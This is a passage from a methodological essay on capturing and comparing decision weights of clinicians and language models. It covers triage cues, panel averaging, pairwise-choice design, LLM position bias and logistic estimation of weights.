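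*Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* (Yang and Thompson, 2016) compares nurses' judgments with patients' outcomes. Yang and Thompson drew 25 cases at random from 673 patient records and asked 34 experienced nurses and 63 students whether each patient was at risk of acute deterioration. They counted a patient as at risk if the patient had gone to intensive care, needed resuscitation or died. They correlated each cue with these outcomes and with each participant's judgments, then rescaled the correlations to add up to 1.

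| Cue | Weight from outcomes | Median weight, paper cases |
|---|---|---|
| Respiration rate | 0.320 | 0.275 |
| Consciousness | 0.301 | 0.245 |
| Heart rate | 0.248 | 0.265 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Temperature | 0.052 | 0.149 |

The participants relied on temperature almost three times as much as they should have. Their other median weights are close to the weights from the outcomes, but individuals varied widely. The outcome standard also depends partly on human judgment, since clinicians decide who goes to intensive care.

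Correct weights can also change from place to place. In *Use of Clinical Judgment Analysis to Explain Regional Variations in Physicians' Accuracies*, Tape, Heckerling and colleagues (1991) studied 1,119 emergency patients with suspected pneumonia in Illinois, 150 in Nebraska and 142 in Virginia. Physicians estimated the probability that a chest X-ray would show pneumonia. Their accuracy was 0.41 in Illinois, 0.66 in Nebraska and 0.55 in Virginia. The three groups differed markedly in how they weighed asthma, cough, rapid breathing, age and sex.

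The Nebraska and Illinois physicians used different weights, and the best weights, calculated from each site's own patients, differed in much the same way. At every site the physicians were close to optimal for the people they treated, and Illinois had lower accuracy mainly because pneumonia was harder to diagnose in its patients. An evaluator who took the Nebraska physicians as the standard would have wrongly marked the Illinois physicians down for their weights. A language model that learned from one population and a clinician who works with another could also differ because the populations differ. For triage, nobody could check this by calculating the best weights for each population.

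### What happens when a panel is averaged

Averaging several experts' weights evens out personal differences, but it can produce a policy that none of them holds. Suppose one clinician gives urgency a weight of 3 and remaining life a weight of 1, while a second gives urgency 1 and remaining life 3. The average is 2 for each attribute. If the two attributes are uncorrelated and vary equally, the clinicians' *G* with each other is 0.60, while a language model with equal weights has a *G* of 0.89 with each of them.

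The model would therefore match each clinician better than the clinicians match each other, and it would score a perfect 1 against their average. A model that copied the first clinician exactly would score 0.89 against the average, so an evaluator might try to correct it.

Pooling also makes consistent experts look erratic. If both clinicians applied their weights without error, each would have an *R* of 1. A single regression fitted to all their judgments would find the equal weights and explain 80 percent of the variance, an *R* of 0.89. The remaining 20 percent would come entirely from disagreement between the clinicians, but it would look like noise in the output.

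Majority votes have a stranger defect, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Take three clinicians, of whom one goes only by urgency, one only by benefit and one only by remaining life, and three patients with these scores:

| Patient | Urgency | Benefit | Remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The panel prefers patient X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. A weighted sum gives each patient a single score, so it can't produce circular preferences like these. No set of weights can therefore reproduce the panel's preferences, although a very simple rule describes each member's.

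An average of several doctors' weights can match the weights of a real doctor. For current severity, the midpoint between the first two Irish doctors in the table above is about 46 percent for mobility and 51 percent for pain, which are almost exactly the third doctor's weights. For future disability, however, the 28 doctors' average was 18 percent for mobility, 21 for self-esteem, 14 for sleep, 30 for motivation and 17 for pain, and only one of the 28 came within 15 points of it on all five cues.

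Discussion doesn't reliably bring a panel into agreement. Kirwan, Chaput De Saintonge and colleagues, in *Clinical judgement analysis*, concluded that rheumatologists as a group have no single policy. When two clinicians who wanted to coordinate their choice of patients for an international study discussed their decisions for an hour, their agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.64. It reached 0.76 only after they had seen and discussed each other's captured weights. Kirwan and Currey, in *Analysis of clinical judgment helps to improve agreement*, report that experienced rheumatologists differ widely even after extensive efforts to reach a consensus. A panel that converges after seeing its own weights might be a good standard, but the study will have partly shaped its policy.

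A panel can also agree and be wrong. Kirwan and colleagues describe a study of pulmonary embolism in which doctors gave heart rate the least weight, although it was the best predictor of the diagnosis. The researchers could see this shared mistake because a scan had established who had an embolism. If the judgments couldn't be checked against an outcome, the same mistake would look like consensus. In the same study, the policies of the expert faculty members varied as much as those of the students.

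The membership of the panel matters most when the judgments are about values. In studies of hormone replacement therapy, which Kirwan and colleagues also review, cancer risk was prominent in the physicians' policies, while many patients seemed more concerned about fractures. The patients fell into four groups with different priorities. Physicians who decided about tube feeding for seriously ill patients differed in how much weight they gave the patient's wishes, and the researchers could class them as more or less paternalistic. Averaging the policies of paternalistic and non-paternalistic doctors would produce a moderately paternalistic standard that nobody would have argued for.

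### Fitting each expert separately

All of this favours fitting a separate regression to each expert. The researcher can then look for groups with a clustering program, which treats each expert's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute and puts nearby points together. More clusters always fit better, so the program must include a penalty for adding them. Dwyer and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, on which a lower score is better.

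For future disability, the program found two clusters of doctors. Nine relied mostly on mobility (41 percent on average) and pain (37 percent). The other 19 relied on motivation (39 percent), self-esteem (28 percent) and sleep (18 percent), and gave mobility and pain less than 8 percent each. A language model that matched the average of all 28 would have had weights between those of the first group, which took a biomedical view, and the second, which took a psychosocial one.

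For current severity, the program kept one cluster rather than two because one had the lower score (127.84 against 139.01). Dwyer and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors were more consistent. But the single cluster includes both the doctor who gave pain 98 percent and the one who gave it 3 percent. A single cluster means only that the program found no clear gap between groups, and such gaps are hard to find with only 28 people.

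Separate fits have a drawback when each expert has judged only a few cases, because every weight then contains a good deal of estimation error. A *multilevel model* reduces the problem by fitting all the experts at once while still letting their weights differ. It treats expert *j*'s weight on attribute *k* as

$$w_{jk} = \mu_k + u_{jk}$$

where μ is the average weight and *u* is this expert's departure from it. The model assumes that the departures follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, which it estimates from the data. If *s* is the standard error of the expert's own fitted weight, then for a single attribute the best estimate is roughly

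$$\lambda \times \text{own weight} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{average weight}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Suppose a clinician's own fit gives urgency a weight of 5, the average is 3, and τ and *s* are both 1. Then λ is 0.5 and the estimate is 4. With enough extra cases to halve the standard error *s*, λ would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 4.6, closer to the clinician's own fit.

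The estimate of τ shows how much the experts really differ in the weight they give an attribute. The raw spread of separately fitted weights is too wide because it includes estimation error. In the example, its standard deviation would be √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, when the true figure is 1. A language model's weight could fall inside the raw spread just because the experts' weights were measured imprecisely.

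The bell curve is a poor assumption when the experts form separate clusters. It would pull the estimates for the nine biomedical and 19 psychosocial doctors towards a middle where there were almost no doctors. It is worth plotting each expert's separate fit before choosing a multilevel model, and fitting the clusters separately if the plot shows a gap.

### Placing the model among the experts

A researcher who wants to know whether a language model's policy is unusual can treat it as one more member of the panel:

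1. Give every expert and the language model the same question, the same pairs and the same information about each patient. The model should judge as many pairs as each expert does, because extra data would make its weights less noisy than theirs.
2. Repeat some pairs for every judge, well apart from the first showing. Experts need this as much as models do: Kirwan and Currey, in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV Rheumatologists' assessments of disease remain stable*, found a correlation of only 0.76 when seven specialists judged duplicate cases.
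3. Fit each judge separately and calculate *G* for every two judges.
4. For each judge, find the highest *G* with any other judge, and see where the model ranks.

The fourth step uses the nearest judge because an average can mislead. If ten clinicians have weights of 3 and 1 and ten have weights of 1 and 3, as in the earlier example, each clinician's average *G* with the other 19 is 0.79. A language model with equal weights has an average *G* of 0.89 with the clinicians, so it appears to be the most typical judge. But the model comes last when each judge is ranked by *G* with the nearest other judge, because its highest *G* with any clinician is 0.89, while every clinician has a colleague with a *G* of 1.

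Chandak, Alkin and colleagues also used the spread among individuals when they compared models with 25 physicians, but they measured distance from the pooled weights. That works if the physicians form one group, but if they form two, a model whose weights fall between the groups will pass too easily.

Ranking last on a small panel is weak evidence that a language model differs from the experts. If its weights came from the same population as those of the *n* experts, it would rank last with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which is 17 percent with five experts and 5 percent with 19. A model that ranks well has weights like those of at least one expert, but that expert could still be a bad example, as the bank's past credit decisions were.

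## Designing the pairs and collecting the choices

If all the pairs are easy, a language model and a clinician can make the same choice on every one despite having different policies. Researchers therefore need pairs that would reveal a difference in weights, and a way of presenting them that doesn't itself cause the model and the clinician to choose differently.

### Choosing and coding the attributes

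The attributes should be ones that people consider when they make the decision. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* reviews 18 choice experiments. To choose attributes, researchers drew on earlier literature in 17 of them, interviews or focus groups in 11, and experts in 9, but only 4 experiments used all three sources. Most experiments had four to seven attributes, each with two to four possible values, or *levels*.

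Judges should see attributes in their original units where possible. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) gives the example of stating an age in years instead of writing "young", which is already partly a judgment. The urgency score in the triage example has the same fault, because a clinician would normally work out urgency from a blood pressure or a description of pain.

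### When the case is prose

If the case is a paragraph of text, someone has to decide which attributes it contains and at what level. Using existing annotations, such as those in ValuePrism, a collection of everyday dilemmas labelled with the values at stake, means relying on someone else's decisions.

Coding errors add noise and also distort the estimated weights. Suppose urgency and benefit correlate at 0.5 across the cases, and a perfectly consistent judge goes by urgency alone. A coder reads the urgency of each case from the text, with random errors whose variance is a quarter that of urgency itself. The regression then gives urgency a weight of 0.75 instead of 1. It also gives benefit a weight of 0.125, although the judge ignores benefit, because benefit helps predict the urgency that the coder misread. The judge's *R* drops from 1 to 0.90.

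If the expert and the language model both judge this way, they agree perfectly, but the first term of Tucker's equation comes to only 0.81. The other 0.19 appears as unmodelled agreement. It arises only because both judges read the text correctly, though it could easily be mistaken for a subtle insight they share.

It is safer to fix the attribute values first and write the text from them. The writer can still add an unplanned detail, such as a worried daughter or a long drive to the clinic, so two people should code the finished texts without seeing the intended values or anyone's choices. The language model under study shouldn't code its own cases. If it misread a text the same way when coding and when judging, its coding errors would match its judgments and make it look more predictable than it is.

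### Factorial or representative cases

In a *factorial* design, the researcher combines every level of each attribute with every level of the others. The attributes are then uncorrelated, so their effects are easy to separate. The number of cases grows quickly as attributes are added, so researchers often use a balanced fraction of them. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, had GPT-5.1 play 200 Reddit users choosing between computer monitors. The monitors varied on five attributes with two levels each, which gives 32 possible monitors. Xuan and colleagues selected 16 and paired each with the monitor that had the opposite level on every attribute, so 16 questions covered all 32.

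Brunswik objected to factorial designs because people learn to judge in a world where attributes are correlated. A factorial design can also produce cases that don't exist, such as a patient with a month to live and nine points for long-term benefit. He preferred *representative* sampling, drawing cases from the judge's real environment or building cases with the same correlations.

Even Brunswik's followers rarely removed unrealistic combinations when they made up their cases. Dhami and colleagues found 42 studies in his tradition that used made-up cases, and 33 of them were factorial. None of those 33 removed unrealistic combinations, although Brunswik himself had done so in a 1937 experiment with schematic faces.

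Dhami and colleagues found nine direct tests of whether the design changes the captured weights, with mixed results. In one, livestock experts seemed to use 9 to 11 cues when they rated factorial descriptions of pigs, but fewer than three when they rated photographs. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, gives a statistical explanation. Each expert made 128 judgments of the descriptions and only 16 of the photographs, and the researchers counted a cue as used only if its effect was statistically significant. Many cues were more strongly related to the judgments of the photographs. In another comparison, students choosing cars gave two attributes different weights under the two designs, but both sets of weights predicted new choices equally well.

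How a researcher expresses the weights also matters. For *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982), 14 people judged cases under three different patterns of correlation. Their raw regression weights didn't change significantly, while the standardised weights did. Fourteen people is a small sample for showing that something stays the same, but it is a reason to report raw weights and to give both judges identical cases. (Correlated attributes also affect *G*, which a later section takes up.)

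A sensible compromise for a language model is to estimate the weights from a factorial set that excludes impossible patients, then test them on pairs drawn from real records.

### A factorial study of hiring

A language model doesn't tire, so it can rate every combination in a full factorial design, as Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. The team, from the European freelancer marketplace Malt, studied how Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, rates software developers. They combined skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, working arrangements, employment history, education and a first name that signalled gender and ethnicity into 10,800 profiles. They matched each profile with 16 project descriptions and asked the model to rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 for each of the 172,800 combinations.

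The model scored each combination three times at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness. Only 2.48 percent of the combinations got different scores across the runs. The researchers regressed the average score on the attributes, using a candidate who fitted the project on every attribute as the reference.

| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
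| No history on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Skills close to those required | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic first name | less than 0.01, not significant |

The weighted sum explained 90 percent of the variance. A random forest, a flexible method that can pick up interactions, explained 93 percent, so a more complicated rule would add little.

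The result for daily rates shows why two levels are often too few. The model penalized candidates for asking too much or too little, and its explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience. If the regression had treated the rate as a single number, the two penalties would have largely cancelled, and price would have seemed to have little effect on the model's choices.

The weights also depended on the form of the question. When the model ranked three candidates instead of scoring one at a time, skills became by far the most important attribute, while experience and reputation lost weight. Names and education, which had barely mattered in the scores, gained weight. An audit based on scores could therefore miss a bias that appears when the model chooses between similar candidates.

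Hoffmann and colleagues refer to alignment with human preferences in their full title, but they only describe how they would measure it. Recruiters would rate the same invented profiles, knowing that their ratings would determine the real recommendations they received afterwards, so they would have a reason to answer honestly. At 75 judgments an hour, one recruiter would need about 2,300 hours to rate every combination, so a human study would have to use a small fraction of them. Until someone runs that study, we won't know whether recruiters share the weights recovered from this model.

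### Which pairs are informative

Three attributes with three levels each make 27 patients and 351 pairs. In 189 of those pairs, one patient is at least as good as the other on every attribute, so any judge with positive weights will choose that patient. If the researcher leaves these pairs in, two judges with very different priorities will agree on more than half of the pairs.

Removing them makes the estimated weights a little less precise. In the remaining 162 pairs, a patient who is ahead on one attribute must be behind on another, so the differences in any two attributes correlate at −0.36. This correlation makes the standard errors of the weights about 28 percent larger than they would be if the differences were uncorrelated.

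A few of the one-sided pairs are still useful as a check, as long as they stay out of the regression. *Medical Brain Drain*, a study of Italian medical students' job preferences, included a job offer that was worse in every respect and dropped the five students who chose it. A language model that fails such a check has probably misread the question or is choosing by the position of the options.

Even pairs with a real trade-off may not separate two policies. If the attribute differences are independent and follow a bell curve, two consistent judges disagree on a share of pairs equal to

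$$\frac{\arccos G}{180^\circ}$$

The two judges in the opening example, whose *G* is 0.64, would disagree on 28 percent of random pairs. Two judges with weights of (3, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2), whose *G* is 0.95, would disagree on only 10 percent, so 90 of every 100 random pairs would not help tell them apart. The researcher can write down several plausible policies, work out what each would choose, and include more of the pairs on which they disagree.

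*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) illustrates why the harder pairs matter. Language models judged all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles, and every model put the same two profiles at the top and the same two at the bottom as people did. The models seemed to differ from people in their relative weights.

A set of only close calls would be a mistake, though. Small amounts of noise flip such choices, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an option's position sways language models most when the options are close in quality. The judges will also agree less often than on everyday cases, so the researcher shouldn't present their agreement rate as an estimate of how often they would agree in practice.

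### How many pairs

For numerical judgments, the standard error of the weight on attribute *i* is

$$\text{SE}_i = \frac{s_J}{s_i}\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{(1-R_i^2)(m-k-1)}}$$

where *m* is the number of cases, *k* the number of attributes, and *s*_J and *s*ᵢ the standard deviations of the judgments and the attribute. *R*² is the share of the judgments' variance that the regression explains, and *R*ᵢ² is the share of attribute *i*'s variance that the other attributes explain. Beckstead quotes a recommendation from Thomas Stewart of at least 50 cases for four to ten uncorrelated cues, and one from Ray Cooksey, who wrote a textbook on the method, of 80 or 90.

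With fewer cases, a cue can seem unused even though the judge relies on it. In one of Beckstead's examples, with 30 cases and six cues, a weight fell short of significance, but the test had only a 42 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. By his calculation, ten more cases of the same kind would have made the weight significant. In a study of 26 psychiatrists, tightening the significance threshold reduced the average number of cues counted as used from 2.4 per judge to 1.9 and then to 1.0.

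An either-or choice carries less information than a score, so pairwise designs need more cases. A common rule for choice experiments, due to Johnson and Orme, is

$$N \ge \frac{500\,c}{t\,a}$$

where *N* is the number of respondents, *t* the number of questions each answers, *a* the number of options per question and *c* the largest number of levels of any attribute. It amounts to showing each level about 500 times. *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch* passes on Orme's warning that this is a minimum, which researchers should try to at least double.

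The rule is for pooled samples of people. Applied to a single judge with three-level attributes, it would require 750 pairs. A language model could easily judge that many, but a clinician would need 10 to 19 hours at the 40 to 75 judgments an hour that Stewart considered manageable. The monitor study gives a rough idea of how precise the weights would be with fewer pairs. Its 3,200 choices produced standard errors of about 0.043. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of choices, 200 choices would give about 0.17 and 90 about 0.26. The weight on a monitor's refresh rate was 0.38, so 90 choices would barely distinguish it from zero.

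Researchers can calculate the required sample size in advance. *Sample Size Requirements for Discrete-Choice Experiments in Healthcare* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2015) provides a step-by-step guide. According to *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, the calculation requires the significance level, the desired power, the statistical model, the expected effect sizes and the details of the design. Simulation is often simpler. The researcher invents a judge with known weights, generates noisy choices on the planned pairs, and checks how closely the regression recovers the weights.

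The researcher should keep some pairs out of the fit and use them to test the weights. Dhami and colleagues found that methodologists often recommend such tests but that researchers rarely carry them out. Other pairs should appear twice, to measure how often a judge makes the same choice both times. If the true rate is 80 percent, the estimate will have a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 20 repeated pairs and about 18 with five.

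For the triage example, a workable plan might be:

| | Clinician | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs for estimating weights | 90 | the same 90 |
| Held-out pairs | 25 | the same 25 |
| Repeats | 20 pairs, once more | every pair, five answers per version |
| Order of the two patients | random | both orders |
| Wordings of the question | 1 | 3 |
| Total judgments | 135 | 3,450 |

The model's extra answers show how much its choices depend on order, wording and chance, but they add no new trade-offs. When the researcher compares the model with the experts, it is fairer to use one answer per pair, with the pair presented in the same order and wording that the clinician saw.

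### Written cases and simulated patients

A short written case, or *vignette*, leaves out most of what a clinician would notice in person. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* (Yang, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters. The 97 nurses and students whose paper judgments appeared in the previous section judged the same patients again five to seven days later in a simulated ward, where a computerised mannequin breathed audibly next to a bedside monitor. Participants heard the patient call out for his wife, whereas the written case had said that he reacted to voice.

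| Average | Paper cases | Mannequin |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the outcome (*r*ₐ) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Matching index (*G*) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Linear consistency (analogue of *R*) | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Repeat consistency (phi coefficient) | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The participants were less accurate with the mannequin, and neither kind of consistency changed significantly. Yang and colleagues attribute this to poorer matching, although the drop in *G* was borderline significant (*p* = 0.051). Everyone did the paper cases first, but familiarity should have helped with the mannequin, so the order probably doesn't explain the drop.

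A language model tested on vignettes could have the same problem. It might weigh five numbers much as the expert does when they are listed together, but differently when they are scattered through a long patient record, and its consistency on the vignettes would not reveal the difference. The nurses' weights changed little, however. Their average relative weight on respiration rate, the most important cue, was 0.57 on paper and 0.56 with the mannequin. Vignettes are a reasonable place to start if the researcher also puts the same attribute values into some full-length records and checks whether the weights stay similar.

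The expert's policy may also shift between written cases and real ones. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners' answers to written cases did not correlate significantly with how often they referred real patients. A model that matched such a doctor's written answers might not match what the doctor does in the clinic.

### Collecting choices from a language model

Each pair should go to the model in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones and a skipped row can't shift the whole list, as may have happened in Kohane's study. The model should also see every pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three small models compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. When the order was reversed, the models' verdicts, which should have reversed too, failed to do so in 25, 44 and 76 percent of cases.

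The size of the effect varies greatly between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports position coefficients of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favour the second option. If these are log-odds, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second of two equally good options 91 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 53 percent. Newer and larger models may show a smaller effect, but this is easy to test.

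Ignoring position effects makes it harder to tell whether a model has the wrong weights or applies the right ones erratically. *OSCAR* (2026) proves that a fit without a term for position underestimates how sensitive a judge is to real differences. For close pairs shown in both orders, a position effect of 1 shrinks the fitted weights to about 79 percent of their true size, and an effect of 2.35 shrinks them to 32 percent. The model would look erratic even though its departures from the weighted sum were entirely systematic. The researcher should therefore keep the raw answers from both orders and record which patient came first. The order of the attributes within each description can vary at random. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that random orderings of the answer options in a scoring task worked about as well as exactly balanced ones, and that about three orderings brought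 most of the benefit.

The wording of the question can also bias the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes maths comparison problems in which the word "more" or "less" in the question steered models towards that answer. In triage, the researcher could ask who should get the appointment in some versions and who should wait in others. The two wordings have to mean the same thing, since a question about who is sicker would call for different weights.

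A single-letter answer is easy to record. Free text includes the model's stated reasons, but somebody has to code it, and some answers won't contain a clear choice. The kind of output can also change the conclusion. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) had five models read matched résumés and produce a salary estimate, a ranking of job titles and a short rationale, and the three outputs led to different conclusions about bias. The best format is the one closest to how people will use the model. If the model will normally reason before answering, it should do so in the test and put its final choice on a separate line. Xuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better and answered more consistently when it chose between two options than when it ranked a longer list.

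Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. At 0 the model takes the most probable word each time, so a preference of 51 to 49 can produce the same answer on every run. Some variation remains even then, so *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gave each résumé to each model 20 times at temperature 0. In the monitor study, choices were similar at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The main run should use the temperature at which people will use the model, and a second run at another setting will show whether temperature affects the choices.

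The researcher should record refusals as a separate category. If a model declines mostly when the patients differ in age, dropping those pairs removes evidence about how it weighs age. The researcher can report refusals by attribute and reword the question to ask again, but shouldn't fill in the missing choices.

The record should include the exact model version, the date, the system prompt and all the settings. The model family's name isn't enough, because GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano had very different weights in Weller and Barkett's court study.

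### Collecting choices from the expert

The clinician should answer in the same form as the model, but can't start afresh for every pair. Members of the public tire quickly, and most participants in the preparatory work for *Assessing preferences for HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) delivery services via online pharmacies* said they could manage 7 to 10 choices. Experienced judges can do far more. Beckstead reports that 15 judges took an average of 32 minutes to judge 80 cases with eight cues each. The 135 judgments in the plan above would still take between two and three and a half hours, so it makes sense to spread them over three sessions, with the pairs in random order. The sessions are too long if the clinician becomes less consistent towards the end of each one.

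Memory is a problem mainly for the repeated pairs. A clinician who recognises a pair may repeat the earlier answer to be consistent. The repeats should therefore come in a separate session at least several days later, with the patients' names changed and, in half the pairs, their order swapped. *Quantifying patient preferences for inpatient pharmacist consultation* repeated the first of its nine questions as the tenth, which is quick but leaves little time for forgetting. Skipping the expert's repeats would be worse, because people's answers to such questions are not stable. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes this instability in studies on kidney allocation.

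Forced choice has advantages for people too. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 1,700 people with hiring experience chose between pairs of candidates. The researchers preferred choices to ratings because people use rating scales differently and may be tempted to give the answer that looks good. A score from −10 to +10 would yield more information per pair and suit Tucker's equation better, but Dhami and colleagues criticise studies that ask for a rating when the real decision is yes or no. One option is to ask both judges for the choice first and then for its strength.

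### Signs of a bad design

Researchers can detect near-duplicate attributes before anyone judges a case. An attribute's *tolerance* is the share of its variance that the other attributes don't explain, 1 − *R*ᵢ² in the formula above. Rules of thumb set the minimum acceptable tolerance at 0.10, 0.20 or 0.40, with stricter limits for small samples. In the nurse study, level of consciousness had a tolerance of 0.18, so with numerical judgments, estimating its weight as precisely as an uncorrelated cue's would have required more than five times as many cases. Yang and colleagues had only 20 distinct cases, and many of their regressions had such large standard errors that they left out consciousness, the second most important of the five cues by the outcome weights in the previous section.

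A strong position effect shows up as a large intercept, the part of the fitted equation that doesn't depend on the attributes. In the monitor study the intercept was 0.795, slightly larger than the weight on any attribute. Every monitor in that design was paired with its mirror image, so the intercept should have been close to zero. The most likely explanation is that the model favoured one position, choosing it roughly two times in three when the monitors were otherwise equal. Xuan and colleagues instead added the intercept to the value of the best and worst monitors.

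A shortage of informative pairs is harder to notice, because the regression may still predict the choices very well. A useful test is to predict the expert's held-out choices with two crude rules, one that weights all the attributes equally and one that uses only the most important attribute. If both rules do about as well as the fitted weights, the pairs don't distinguish between these policies, and a language model that followed either rule would appear to share the expert's priorities.

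## Estimating the weights from pairwise choices

The researcher codes each choice as 1 if the judge gave the appointment to the first-listed patient and 0 otherwise. To estimate the weights from these data, the researcher needs to assume how the weights produce choices.

### The logistic choice model

Suppose the judge adds up each patient's weighted attributes, makes a random error in each total, and picks the patient with the higher result. Patient A then wins if

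$$\sum_k w_k\,(x_{Ak}-x_{Bk}) > \varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A$$

where the *x*s are the attribute values and the *ε*s are the errors. Only the differences between the two patients matter. Anything they share, such as the clinic, cancels out, so no number of choices can reveal its weight.

Researchers usually assume that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. This is mostly for convenience, because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, which has a simple formula. The result is the logit model, which *Heterogeneity in General Multinomial Choice Models* (2020) calls the most common model for studying choices. If *d*ₖ is the difference between the patients on attribute *k*, the probability of choosing A is

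$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z=\beta_0+\beta_1d_1+\dots+\beta_kd_k$$

The intercept, β₀, measures position bias. With an intercept of 0.5, the first-listed patient is chosen in 62 percent of the pairs in which the patients are equal on every attribute. If the coefficient on urgency is 1, being listed first has the same effect as an extra half point of urgency.

The software then finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. But these coefficients aren't the weights themselves. Each one is the weight multiplied by a scale factor μ, which is larger when the errors are smaller:

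$$\beta_k=\mu\,w_k, \qquad \text{variance of each error}=\frac{\pi^2}{6\mu^2}$$

(*Nested logit* (2026) uses this variance formula for a more elaborate choice model.) If the typical error doubles and the weights stay the same, every coefficient halves. If the weights and errors both double, every choice stays the same. We can therefore estimate the ratios between a judge's weights, and their size relative to the errors, but not the absolute size of either.

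### Same policy, smaller coefficients

Suppose the expert's coefficients for urgency, benefit and decades of remaining life are (2, 1, 0.5). Model X has (1, 0.5, 0.25) and model Y has (0.5, 1, 2).

| The first patient, compared with the second | Expert | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| is one point more urgent | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| has one more decade to live | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| is one point more urgent but has one decade less | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

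The table gives the probability of choosing the first patient. On the first pair alone, X and Y both seem to share the expert's preferences but apply them less consistently. On the third pair, X still favors the expert's choice, though less reliably than the expert does, while Y usually chooses the other patient.

The expert and X both have weights in the proportions 4:2:1, so they have the same policy. Y's weights are in the proportions 1:2:4. As shown earlier, *G* equals the cosine between the two lists of coefficients when the attributes are uncorrelated and vary equally. This cosine is 1 for the expert and X, and 0.57 for the expert and Y.

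The length of the list shows how predictable the choices are from the coded attributes. It is 2.29 for the expert and for Y, but only 1.15 for X. Anything that makes the choices harder to predict shortens the list, including random answers, coding mistakes and rules that a weighted sum can't express.

Economists who study travel have long used the same distinction when they divide a traveller's coefficient on time by the coefficient on cost to find how much money an hour is worth. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) shows that a factor that multiplies both coefficients cancels from this ratio. In triage, the corresponding ratio is an exchange rate between attributes. The expert and X both treat a point of urgency as worth two points of benefit, while Y treats it as worth half a point. If only one of a model's coefficients is smaller than the expert's, both the exchange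 rates and the policy change.

Noise also makes the policy harder to measure. In the previous section, 90 choices gave a standard error of about 0.26 for each coefficient. If the errors in the estimates are independent, the expert's exchange rate of 2 has a standard error of about 0.6, while model X's has one of about 1.2. These figures come from the delta method, which Hess explains gives the same standard error as estimating the ratio directly. When the coefficient in the denominator is near zero, the ratio becomes useless, and it is better to compare whole lists of proportions.

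### Testing for a difference in policy

Two judges with the same policy can have different logistic coefficients if one is more erratic than the other. *Do nurses reason ‘adaptively’ in time limited situations* compares nurses' logistic coefficients with and without time pressure, using a Chow test of whether the differences are zero. If time pressure only made the nurses more erratic, all their coefficients would shrink in proportion, and the test could give a significant result even though their policy hadn't changed.

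A better test for triage compares two joint fits to both judges' choices. The first fit gives each judge a separate set of coefficients. The second requires the model's coefficients to equal the expert's multiplied by a single positive number. If the second fit is much worse, the judges weight the attributes in different proportions. With three attributes, the first fit has six free parameters and the second has four, so the likelihood-ratio statistic has two degrees of freedom.

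For judges with exactly the coefficients in the example and standard errors of 0.26, the two tests would give approximately these statistics, ignoring chance variation in the estimates:

| Comparison | Equal coefficients (significant above 7.8) | Equal proportions (significant above 6.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and model X | 9.7 | 0 |
| Expert and model Y | 33 | 33 |

The usual test would wrongly suggest that X has different priorities from the expert.

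### When a model never wavers

Current language models often give the same answer every time, which can make the weights difficult to estimate. If a model's choices all agree with some weighted sum, increasing the coefficients proportionally always makes those choices more probable, so no finite coefficients fit best. Statisticians call this *separation*. In practice, the software stops at an arbitrary point and reports very large coefficients with very large standard errors.

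The usual remedy is a penalty for large coefficients. Ridge regression subtracts a multiple of the squared coefficients from the log-likelihood. Firth's method uses a milder penalty which, in the simplest case, is equivalent to adding half a choice for each option. Both give finite answers, but the size of those answers comes largely from the penalty or the number of pairs. Take a model that chooses the more urgent patient every time, in pairs that differ by one point of urgency and nothing else:

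| Method | Pairs | Coefficient on urgency |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90 | no finite value |
| Ridge, penalty of 0.1 | 90 | 5.2 |
| Ridge, penalty of 1 | 90 | 3.3 |
| Ridge, penalty of 10 | 90 | 1.6 |
| Firth | 90 | 5.2 |
| Firth | 900 | 7.5 |

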